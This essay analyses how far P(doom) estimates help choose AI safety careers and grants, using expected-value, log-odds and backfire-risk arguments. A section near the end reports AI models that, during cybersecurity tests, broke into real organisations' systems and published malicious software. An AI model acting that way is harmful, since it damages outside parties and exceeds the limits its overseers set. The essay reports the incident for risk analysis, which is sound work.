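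Another error is to define a problem broadly when judging its scale but narrowly when counting who works on it. In the example above, the 50 people might be those who describe their job as preventing AI-enabled power grabs. Many judges, journalists and election officials also make power grabs harder. If their work were equivalent to that of another 950 people, adding one person would increase the total effort by 0.1% rather than 2%, and would reduce the risk by 2 in a million rather than 40. Work on loss of control would then be four times as effective. The choice between problems can therefore depend on who is counted as working on each.

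Coefficient Giving, the foundation where the framework began, uses it to choose causes. Its *Strategic cause selection* describes the criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. *Our Grantmaking So Far* says that using the same process to choose grants within a cause would be unnecessarily unwieldy and slow. A funder who has already chosen AI risk is past the stage the framework was meant for, and has to look at what particular projects would do.

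### Is AI safety work a Pascal's mugging?

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that paying him has the higher expected value. Most people think it would be absurd to pay. Critics who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging mean that the case for it also relies on a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. Supporters often answer that P(doom) is high, so the chance isn't minuscule.

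The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that both sides are wrong. In his version, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a bajillion, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

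Nobody should find that convincing. The coin would land heads half the time anyway, so paying him lowers the probability of hell by half of one in a bajillion. This is the difference $r_B - r_A$ from the rule for comparing actions, and it would be almost as small if hell were 99% likely. Whether something is a mugging depends on how likely you are to make a difference. P(doom) is an upper limit on that chance, since nobody can avert more risk than there is, but a high limit is not evidence that anyone can get close to it.

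Thornley nevertheless thinks the chance is high enough in the case of AI. He argues that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. They can influence someone who influences someone with power, so he thinks their chances are far better than one in a bajillion. This is the weakest part of his argument. Many other people are just as close to those leaders, and some of them want the opposite. One in a hundred million would also be far better than one in a bajillion, but it isn't obvious that a person should build a career on those odds. A commenter claimed that one conversation with a policymaker does far more than almost any other intervention, but cited only personal experience.

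Another commenter called the whole thing a straw man, because everyone they knew who declined to fund AI safety already thought the chance of *influencing* the outcome was too low. The reply was that this chance is the right thing to argue about. A more substantial objection is that people who cite a high P(doom) are often discussing what society should do. If AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, it is fairly safe to assume that the world, or the US government, could do something about it. Thornley accepted this for governments, but he had mostly seen the argument used to answer individuals who feared they were being mugged into a career. For them, he thought the missing premise, that a high P(doom) means *you* can avert doom, was too doubtful to leave unstated.

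Small contributions can also add up. Suppose a huge number of people could each hand over a wallet, and together they would make the coin certain to land heads. If each refused because their individual effect was tiny, everyone would risk hell to save some wallets. The commenter who made this point concluded that the worry about mugging fails wherever many small actions jointly make a large difference. This is a good answer if safety work accumulates in that way. It fails if a thousand researchers together achieve as little as one, which could be true even if P(doom) is high.

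People also disagree about how small a chance is too small. Somebody who put the effect of a typical safety career at about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, said that this still felt Pascalian. A critic pointed out that people vote, fight in wars and campaign for long-shot policies, and would happily enter a lottery with those odds if the expected return were positive. The first person answered that voting takes an hour, whereas a career takes decades, so the cost matters as well as the odds. Neither of them could have settled this with a better P(doom). (Thornley's stranger can at worst do nothing, while safety work might also raise the risk.)

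### Estimates per person and per dollar

It would help to know whether 50 in a million is anywhere near the truth. There is no experiment to consult, because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* observes, nobody can start up several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. The writer of *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* knew of no work that directly estimated how much different projects reduce P(doom). A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* gives one reason why such estimates are scarce. AI changes so quickly that any estimate soon goes out of date, which makes it less worth producing. (GiveWell is the charity evaluator known for estimating what it costs to save a life.)

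The estimates that do exist are mostly the work of individuals over a few hours or weeks. In April 2026, Hazem, in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, a first-year student choosing a career, tried to find a floor for the value of one more early-career researcher. He began with a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and assumed that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the risk. A graduate starting in 2029 would contribute about 1.7 years of average-quality work before AGI arrived, against a field total of roughly 15,000. He also assumed that 30% of this contribution would not have happened otherwise. Together these inputs give

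$$0.0075 \times 0.05 \times \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.7}{15{,}000}\right) \times 0.3 \approx 0.00000002$$

or about 2 in 100 million. He counted roughly 90 billion present and future people as being at stake, so even this tiny cut was worth as much as giving about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

In May a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which Hazem had attributed the 0.75%, told him that its published estimate was 25%. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources and help with the draft, left the text as it was, but he now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% makes the estimated reduction in risk 33 times larger, or about 6 in 10 million. The change matters a great deal when comparing safety work with malaria nets, but not when comparing two safety careers. The total depends just as much on the figure of 5% per doubling,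 which came from a comment on somebody else's post. Hazem says he could find no empirical basis for it.

Another rough calculation from April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, estimates the whole field's effect on the risk and divides it equally among researchers. In the low estimate, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point over 20 years, an expected reduction of 0.01 in a million per researcher. In the middle estimate, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points, or 10 in a million per researcher. The two results differ by a factor of 1,000, and the writer admits to "gigantic error bars". The low estimate implies that saving a life takes about a year of work, and the middle estimate implies about five minutes.

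Older figures are higher. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, from 2023, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe and offers three models that it calls "extremely naive". One assumes that growing the field to 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points in total, with equal progress per doubling. When the field had 350 people, one more would avert

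$$0.2 \times \frac{\ln(351/350)}{\ln(100{,}000)} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 50 microdooms. With 1,000 people already at work, the same formula gives about 17, so the estimate has aged along with the field. A second model assumes steady progress up to 10,000 people and gives 10. The third assumes that the field of 350 was already cutting the risk by 10 points and that a tenth of its members did 90% of the good. The average person then averts 286 microdooms but the median person only 31, so it matters a lot whether a funder can tell in advance who the exceptional people are.

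The highest of these figures is almost 30,000 times the lowest. Each is somebody's guess about what the whole field achieves, or what doubling it would achieve, divided by the amount of effort involved, rather than an independent measurement. Simple division also tends to exaggerate a newcomer's effect. According to a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an earlier estimate from 2022, 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so the marginal person adds less than the average.

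Estimates per dollar have the same weakness. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published in July 2026 but written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, assumes that the AI safety community has cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. It also assumes that the community has between 300 and 10,000 members, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year over three to seven years. On these assumptions, a cut of 0.01 points costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. SoGive itself doubted several of the inputs. The website described in *Introducing Impact List*, which ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do, has put the cost for AI safety at about $1.2 million per one-in-a-million cut in risk, or $120 million per 0.01 points. That falls inside SoGive's range, but the range is too wide for the agreement to mean much. Language models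 did most of the research behind the site's figures, and the site doesn't distinguish average from marginal effectiveness.

Economists have a better-developed method for the other half of the problem, valuing a given reduction in risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from what people pay to avoid other dangers, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified without counting future generations. But he says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, which discusses his results, noticed that the summary left out how much risk reduction a dollar buys.

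When estimates are this uncertain, a funder shouldn't just pick the project with the largest one. In 2011 Karnofsky argued against taking expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. If most projects achieve little, a speculative calculation that makes one look a thousand times better than the rest is more likely to contain a large error than to be right. The funder should adjust the estimate a long way towards what projects of that kind usually achieve, and further when the evidence is weaker.

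She can get more from an estimate that follows one project step by step. Suppose a $3 million grant has a 20% chance of producing a usable tool for detecting deceptive AI systems. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the leading company adopts the tool, and adoption would cut the risk by half a percentage point. There is also a 30% chance that nobody else would have built it in time. Then the expected cut is

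$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.005 = 0.00003$$

or 30 in a million, which works out at $10 million per 0.01 points. These numbers are invented too, but she can question each of them separately. Engineers may know whether the tool is feasible, and the company can say whether it would use it. She might also learn something from earlier grants, for instance by comparing fellows who narrowly got into a training programme with applicants who narrowly missed out.

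*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests two prices for comparison. Funders should be eager to pay up to about $5.4 million per 0.01 points, because at that price the money available for reducing existential risk would be enough to eliminate it. They should be very suspicious of anything above about $3 billion, since that is roughly what it would cost if tens of millions of people worked on the problem for decades. The $10 million project falls between the two, much nearer the lower price. That lower price depends on the total risk from all causes. If the total were half as large, the same money would have half as much risk to remove, so the lower price would rise to $10.8 million and the project would cost less than that. But so would any rival costing $10 million or less per 0.01 points, and the funder would still prefer the cheapest.

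## Find out whether the total mixes easy and hard cases

A funder might put P(doom) at 50% for different reasons, and her reason affects how much her money will achieve. She may think that making AI safe is moderately hard, so that the outcome depends on luck and on how much work people do. Or she may think it is either so easy that humanity will almost certainly succeed or so hard that humanity will almost certainly fail, without knowing which.

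A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of even odds between a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe and a world with a 99% risk. Extra safety work would probably achieve little in either world, because the first has little risk left to remove and the second is unlikely to be made safe by some extra effort. Another commenter couldn't see how this differed from even odds between 27% and 73%. Both give an overall risk of 50%, but extra safety work could be worth far more in the second case.

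### An S-shaped curve

Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety work exceeds some threshold, and that quality depends partly on effort and partly on luck. If the expected quality is far below the threshold, humanity would need extraordinary luck to survive, even with a little more effort. More effort also makes little difference if the expected quality is far above the threshold, because only extraordinarily bad luck could then cause a catastrophe. The probability of survival therefore rises with effort along an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.

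Write $s$ for the probability of survival, $q$ for the expected quality of the work and $t$ for the threshold. If luck follows what statisticians call a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then in suitable units

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q-t)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{s}{1-s} = q - t$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of survival. One more unit of quality adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the threshold is. The effect on the probability depends on the slope of the curve, $s(1-s)$. The table also gives the effect of adding 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.65.

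| Risk of doom | Slope $s(1-s)$ | Gain in survival from a push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 5.5 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.6 points |

The earlier comparison between loss of control and concentration of power relied on the assumption that a given effort removes the same fraction of a risk at any starting level. On the logistic curve, this is roughly true of low risks, since the push removes 39% of a 1% risk and 37% of a 10% risk. But it is far from true of high risks, where the same push removes only 6% of a 90% risk and 0.6% of a 99% risk.

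Yudkowsky used this curve to explain why some projects aren't worth rescuing. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in 2017, an investor asks a security expert to advise a careless company that builds trading drones. She says that even raising the chance that the drones are secure from 0% to 10% would be valuable. The expert answers that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. The odds against success are perhaps a million to one, and good advice, tactfully given, might improve them to 200,000 to one, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. The expert thinks it could make sense to look for improvements if the project had started with a 15% chance. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would then raise the chance to 47%.

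If everyone knew how hard the problem was, P(doom) would help show how much extra work would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky has written that he worked hardest when he thought survival was around 50% likely, because extra work changes the odds more at that point. But hardly anyone claims to know how hard the problem is, and a total of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that extra work would change the odds much.

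### Two ways to reach 50%

Suppose the funder can pay for a programme that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of survival in any world. If the risk is certain to be 50%, the programme raises the chance of survival by 12.2 points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the programme adds 0.4 points in the easy world and 0.6 in the hard one, or about 0.5 on average. P(doom) is 50% in both cases, but the programme does about 24 times as much good in the first. If the risk is equally likely to be 27% or 73%, the average gain is 9.8 points, so the programme does 19 times as much good in one of the puzzled reader's two examples as in the other.

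For small projects there is an exact rule. Let $S$ be the overall probability of survival, averaged over all the worlds the funder considers possible. The average slope is then

$$S(1-S) - \text{Var}(s)$$

where $\text{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the survival probability across those worlds. P(doom) fixes the first term, which is an upper limit. The more the funder's worlds differ from each other, the less of it remains. For 1% or 99%, the average slope is 0.25 minus 0.2401, which leaves 0.0099.

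A low total can be a mixture too. One sceptic of P(doom) gives the example of Harriet, who assigns 5% to a theory on which AI kills everyone almost whatever people do, 70% to a theory with a 1% risk, and 25% to the view that AI is mostly hype and the risk is around one in a trillion. Her total is 5.7%, but five points of it come from the first theory, on which almost nothing helps. The funder's programme would cut her total by about 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 points if she were sure that the risk was 5.7%.

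Someone with a mixed total may have more to gain from finding out which world she is in. Another forum commenter compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. The estate agent puts the risk of fire at 10% a year, so the buyer considers a fire blanket and expensive insurance. A builder then tells her that houses wired by Smith have a 50% annual risk, while the others have about 1%. If Smith wired her house, she should sell it or replace the wiring, and if he didn't, she can save the money on insurance. The plan based on the 10% average suits neither case, so her next step is to find out who did the wiring.

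The equivalent question about AI is much harder to answer, but the answer could be very valuable if it changed what people did. Someone who learned that she was in the 99% world might stop funding ordinary safety research and campaign for a ban instead. If she could fund only the programme that adds 0.5 points everywhere, she would just learn that its benefit was 0.4 or 0.6 points instead of 0.5, which probably wouldn't change her mind.

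### Which uncertainty to split

An objector in the same discussion thought it made no sense to assign probabilities to these probabilities. A coin may have an objective bias that people can be unsure about, but it is less clear that a house has an objective chance of burning down, or that AI has one of destroying humanity. On this view, the builder's story is just more evidence, and the buyer should combine everything into one probability.

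She should do that if she is placing a bet. But to choose a project, even if she doesn't believe in objective chances, she needs to separate the facts the project can't change from those it can. A commenter who worked at a philanthropic foundation showed why with an example about drawing balls from urns. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. We can describe this as even odds between a 9.9% and a 10.1% risk, even odds between a 1% and a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Any of these could result from picking an urn at random and then drawing a ball from it.

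In the most extreme description, the draw from the chosen urn is nearly settled in advance, so a project that can only affect that draw does little good. A project that can affect which urn people draw from does more good there than in any other description. The same applies to the even odds between a 1% and a 99% risk. If those odds reflect a permanent fact about how hard it is to make AI safe, safety work does little. But they might reflect uncertainty about whether many careless groups will be able to build advanced AI or only a few careful ones. In that case, a policy that made the careful outcome one percentage point more likely would cut the total risk by 0.98 points. The same policy would achieve nothing if the risk were 50% either way.

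Surveys rarely show which kind of uncertainty people have. In 2022, an entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, asked 42 readers of sites that discuss AI risk how likely they thought each of several steps towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was. The entrant then repeatedly drew answers at random from different respondents and multiplied them. The resulting totals averaged just under 10%, but a third were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%. The entrant concluded that the risk is probably low and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether it is.

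This analysis has several limitations. The spread describes disagreement between people, and the foundation's employee pointed out that they might have been disagreeing about a fixed technical fact or about something policy could change. Multiplying steps also makes low totals common, because one optimistic answer is enough to produce one, and it leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step. Finally, drawing each answer from a different person assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more pessimistic than average about the rest. When the entrant multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average rose to about 17%, which suggests that pessimistic answers tend to go together. If so, the easy and hard worlds are further apart than the random draws imply.

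The essay's headline figure was 1.6% because the entrant averaged the log-odds of the totals instead of the totals themselves. That is the wrong average for a bet, though it can be a sensible way to combine forecasts from several experts. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether your chance of winning a bet is 49% or 1%. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, but averaging the log-odds gives about 9%, so you would turn down some very good bets.

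### Progress in log-odds

In his 2022 April Fools' post, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival. He expected humanity to fail, and recommended that people aim to help it "die with dignity". On this measure, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance goes "from 0% to 0%" after rounding.

This was meant partly to motivate people, who struggle to keep working when success looks impossible and they can't notice their chances doubling. It was also meant to keep them realistic. Yudkowsky worried that desperate people would assume something convenient but false, because they thought everyone was doomed otherwise, and then pursue plans that could only work if it were true. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something turned out easier than expected and people who had kept facing the facts were ready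 to take advantage of it.

A reader who rejected most of the post's factual claims still liked the unit, because people with very different totals can use it to agree on how much a development helps. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99% and the reader puts it at 20%, and researchers then make a spectacular breakthrough. Yudkowsky's estimate might fall to 98% and the reader's to 10%. The reader's estimate has halved while Yudkowsky's has dropped by only about a hundredth, but both now put the odds of survival at roughly double what they were, so they agree that the breakthrough helped by about one bit.

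Another reader compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit makes you ten times likelier to guess the combination, whether the lock has three dials or ten, so you and a friend can agree on how much progress you have made even if you disagree about the number of dials. But a random guess at the remaining digits would work one time in a hundred with three dials and one time in a billion with ten. You would need to know how many dials the lock had before deciding whether to keep going.

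Using log-odds as the goal, rather than as a description of progress, is a problem because expected value depends on the probability of survival, and a given increase in log-odds raises that probability most in worlds of middling risk. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 95% chance that she lives in a hard world, where the risk is 99.9%, and a 5% chance that she lives in an easier one, where it is 50%. Her P(doom) is about 97%. Raising the log-odds of survival by 0.5 in both worlds raises her overall probability of survival by about 0.67 percentage points, and 0.61 of those points come from the easier world. If she had to choose between a project that worked only in the easier world and one that worked only in the hard world, and each raised the log-odds by the same amount, she should choose the one for the easier world, although counting log-odds within each world would make them look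 equally good.

Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions still partly applies here. The pessimist must count the middling world at its 5% weight, and people who start making such assumptions tend to make several. If her project needs three independent lucky events, each 10% likely, the world it depends on has a weight of 0.1%, and the push is worth only 0.012 points there. She would do better to work on the hard world, where the push is worth about 0.06 points. The correct response to the warning is to keep track of the weights, which an expected-value calculation already requires.

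Anyone who literally maximised average log-odds would also make some strange choices. An even chance of a 0.1% or a 1% survival probability gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But its average log-odds are equivalent to a survival probability of only about 0.32%, so this person would take the flat 0.5%. They might even pay to avoid learning which world they were in. A reply in the discussion defended log-odds as a short-term guide while the chances are very low, much as a gambler who expects many more bets should stake only part of her money each time. Over the long run, it accepted, the aim is the absolute probability of survival. (Projects that might lower the odds need separate treatment.)

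### When the order of projects changes

If every project adds a fixed amount of log-odds in all worlds, the funder can rank them without knowing P(doom) or how it is made up. A project that adds 0.02 beats an equally expensive one that adds 0.01 in the easy world, the hard world and any mixture of them. For projects this small, the first is very nearly twice as good in each case, because both benefits are multiplied by the same average slope. She can therefore compare projects with different prices by dividing the log-odds each adds by its cost. The slope affects how much all the projects achieve, and so how they compare with malaria nets.

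The ranking of projects can change when they help in different worlds. Suppose better testing would add 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe in a world with a 50% risk, a new theoretical approach would add 0.3 in a world with a 99% risk, and neither would help anywhere else. If the funder is sure that the risk is 50%, testing lowers it by 2.5 percentage points and theory doesn't lower it at all. Now suppose she thinks the 50% world is only 5% likely and splits the rest of her belief evenly between worlds with 1% and 99% risk. Her total is still 50%, but testing now lowers it by 0.12 points and theory by 0.16, so she should switch to theory.

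If a catastrophe has a value of zero and survival is worth the same whatever the initial risk, the expected value of the future is proportional to the probability of survival. Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% raises that probability from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the expected value by ten. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the expected value by only 1.1. One commenter, arguing that P(doom) matters less than how much people can change it, mistakenly claimed that both cuts would multiply the expected value by ten.

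The two cuts are nevertheless equally valuable, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. The commenter's broader conclusion, that it doesn't matter whether the risk started at 10% or 99%, is therefore correct for this pair. On the logistic curve, the cuts even take the same push, since each multiplies the odds of survival by eleven. But equal pushes give equal gains here because the two examples are symmetric around 50%. The same push from a 50% risk would add almost 42 points.

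### How much depends on the shape

All of these gains assume a logistic curve. Nobody has measured the real curve, and there is no data to fit one to, because humanity gets only one attempt. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue says only that there is "often" such a curve, and his million-to-one odds are an illustration. The argument for this shape is that it follows from a simple account of thresholds and luck, and that probabilities have to flatten out before they reach 0% and 100%.

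The contrast between the two ways of reaching 50% remains large under some changes to that story but not others. If luck follows an ordinary bell curve with the same slope in the middle, the programme gains about 12.3 points when the risk is certainly 50%, almost 14 times the average gain of 0.9 points when it is 1% or 99%. If survival instead rises in a straight line with effort until it reaches 100%, the programme gains 12.5 points in the hard world, where the risk is 99%, as much as it would at 50%. It gains only one point in the easy world, because the risk there is only 1%, so the average is about 6.8 points, a little over half the gain when the risk is certainly 50%. The forum comment's claim that tractability is low either way would then be wrong about the hard world.

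It is also an assumption that the same work adds the same log-odds in every world. If Yudkowsky was right that tools for looking inside neural networks wouldn't help researchers stop a dangerous system, such tools add nothing in the hard world, though they might add a good deal in an easier one. The curve also doesn't show what a push of 0.5 would cost. The funder would have to estimate that for each project, and separately for each kind of world in which the project might work.

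## Check whether the action could raise the risk

Every project the funder has compared so far either helps or does nothing, but real projects can also backfire. A P(doom) of 90% describes how bad the situation is, and a well-meant project could still raise it to 92%, so a high estimate doesn't make every attempt to help worthwhile.

Suppose the funder thinks an action will help with probability $q$, cutting the risk by $g$, and will otherwise raise it by $h$. The expected cut is $qg - (1-q)h$, which is positive only if

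$$q > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

If the action would lower the risk by 1 point when it helps and raise it by 3 points when it backfires, $q$ must exceed 75%. An action that she is 70% sure will help would then raise the risk by 0.2 points on average. (Counting the action's cost would push the required probability higher still.)

P(doom) doesn't appear in this rule. It still doesn't matter if both effects are fractions of the existing risk $r$. If the action removes a fraction $a$ of the risk or adds a fraction $b$, then $g = ar$ and $h = br$, so

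$$q > \frac{br}{ar+br} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose an action would either cut the risk by a tenth of its current level or raise it by three tenths. It needs a 75% chance of helping to break even, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. The starting risk also barely affects the break-even chance for small pushes on the logistic curve, because the curve's slope scales pushes in either direction by about the same factor.

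### Deflecting asteroids

Asteroids are an easier case than AI, because scientists can estimate the natural risk. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) gave odds of about 5,000 to 1 against anyone finding an asteroid during the 21st century that was on course to cause a global catastrophe. Governments could prepare by developing technology to deflect such an asteroid, but the same technology could push another asteroid towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone could guarantee to keep it out of the hands of a Hitler or a Stalin, or of careless technicians.

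A deflection system can't remove more risk than there is, so at best it cuts the risk this century by about 0.02 percentage points. If having the system raises the chance of a human-made impact by more than that, humanity is safer without it.

Sagan and Ostro recommended finding the asteroids first, and cited a proposed telescope survey that would find more than 95% of the dangerous ones within 30 years for $300 million. Governments would probably have decades of warning, so they could wait to develop deflection until they knew they needed it. The plan fails for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only a few months' warning. The survey would also make misuse easier once deflection existed. Of the hundred or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to redirect. If nearly all of the estimated 2,000 were mapped, an attacker might have to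 wait only a few years for one.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that this fear is overstated. Steering an asteroid into a small target is harder than making it miss, and a defender may be able to push it away again. An asteroid is also slow, hard to hide and usable only once, and it might destroy the attacker's own country. A group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons much cheaper.

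These are good reasons to think an attack is unlikely. But Founders Pledge rates the likelihood of asteroid weapons only as "low", and the relevant threshold is 1 in 5,000 per century, so an attack could be very unlikely and still be a bigger danger than the asteroids themselves. A better estimate of the natural risk would help a little, but the two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone would try to hit Earth and could succeed.

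### Safety research that brings deployment forward

People have long argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, was good for safety. It makes models better behaved, and so easier to sell. Wei Dai (2025) generalizes this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them. These leaders probably won't allow deployment until somebody solves those problems. Other problems are too obscure to delay deployment. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai concludes that such work may have negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

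This argument assumes that leaders would wait. One commenter doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies will deploy a flawed system anyway, fixing the flaw is an improvement. Christiano defends human feedback, in Dai's summary, on the grounds that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before the obscure ones. Another commenter thought that fear of advancing capabilities had mostly scared people out of thinking concretely about alignment. A more pessimistic objection was that fixes such as human feedback often make the obscure problems worse, which would be harmful even if nobody deployed anything sooner.

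Suppose that solving a legible problem cuts the risk by 2 percentage points if the company would have deployed anyway, and raises it by 1 point if the company would have waited. The work is then worth doing if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the company would have deployed anyway. Two people with a P(doom) of 80% could easily disagree about whether the chance is that high. One is pessimistic because she thinks companies will deploy anything, so she should fund the work. The other thinks companies will fix every problem they can see, and that a problem they miss will cause the catastrophe, so he should fund something else.

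A project that lowers the risk at first can also start to raise it later. Dai points out that once researchers have made an obscure problem legible, further work on solving it may start to do harm if other obscure problems remain.

### A cautious company joins the race

Anthropic develops some of the most capable AI models while warning that such models could be catastrophic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith presents arguments for and against thinking the world is better off with the company in it. A company like this can intensify the AI race and bring powerful AI sooner, and it may eventually build a system that destroys humanity. But it can also set good standards for testing, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation that its competitors might oppose.

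Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, even allowing for the "sign-uncertainty" (doubt about whether an action helps or harms) that he thinks affects most action on AI. He was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote this, and he acknowledges that a salary and shares can distort a person's views.

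He also separates the company's effect from his own. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks the world is better because they work there. A researcher with a job offer therefore has to estimate what her own work would change, and she could reasonably join a company she wished didn't exist.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how competitors might respond. Pairs of players chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency but faced a risk of a setback that depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.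 If companies behave the same way, a cautious newcomer that pulls ahead could make its rivals more reckless.

But the game differs a lot from the real situation. Unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. In the real race, one company's recklessness could also kill the people at its competitors, which gives a lagging company at least some reason to want everyone to slow down.

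### Safety tests that did harm

Even testing a model for dangerous abilities can backfire. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The models were meant to attack made-up targets on isolated networks, and their instructions said they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests.

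Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, the earliest in April. In four, a model got into one organisation's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

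Anthropic had run the tests without the usual safeguards to measure what the models could really do. That decision made the tests informative, but it also made an accidental internet connection more dangerous. None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, and six bad runs don't show that testing does more harm than good. Anthropic attributes the incidents mostly to faulty operations rather than to the models' goals. This is its own account, and it has said it is discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

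The value of $h$ also isn't fixed. Anthropic says that carefully checking internet access before the tests and monitoring them live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Suppose a similar precaution reduces the damage from a backfire from 3 points to half a point, while the benefit of success stays at 1 point. The required chance of success then drops from 75% to 33%. Paying for the precaution may be much easier than proving that the original plan had a 75% chance of working.

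### Whether to pause or race

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Both concerns could be justified. A pause that everyone observed would reduce the risk of an accident, but a pause by one country might just let a less careful or more hostile country build superintelligence first.

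A commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argued that the decision depends on how bad accidental catastrophe is relative to other people's unwelcome uses of AGI. Both are components of the overall risk. Suppose racing to build AGI raises the risk of an accident by a quarter and halves the risk from others building it first. Two officials who both put the total risk at 20% could still disagree about whether racing would lower it, if they divide that total differently between the two components.

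| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an accident | 16 points | 4 points |
| Risk from others getting there first | 4 points | 16 points |
| Change in accident risk from racing | +4 | +1 |
| Change in the other risk from racing | −2 | −8 |
| Overall effect of racing | +2 | −7 |

The first official should oppose racing and the second should support it. With these effects, racing reduces the total risk whenever the accident risk is less than twice the risk from others. This would also be true if both officials' totals were 2%.

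A P(doom) above 1% isn't enough to determine whether an intervention would raise or lower the risk. The second official puts the accident risk alone at 4%, yet on his figures caution would leave humanity in greater danger. His case contradicts the reply from the essay's author, who argued that 1% is enough because in a perfect world even that chance of extinction would make everybody very cautious.

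Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between two countries. A country that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a winner that paused to work on safety carries no such risk. What matters most in the model is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the stronger side is fairly sure to win, their formulas give two thresholds:

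- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each country does better by racing, even if the other pauses.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each does better by pausing, even if the other races.

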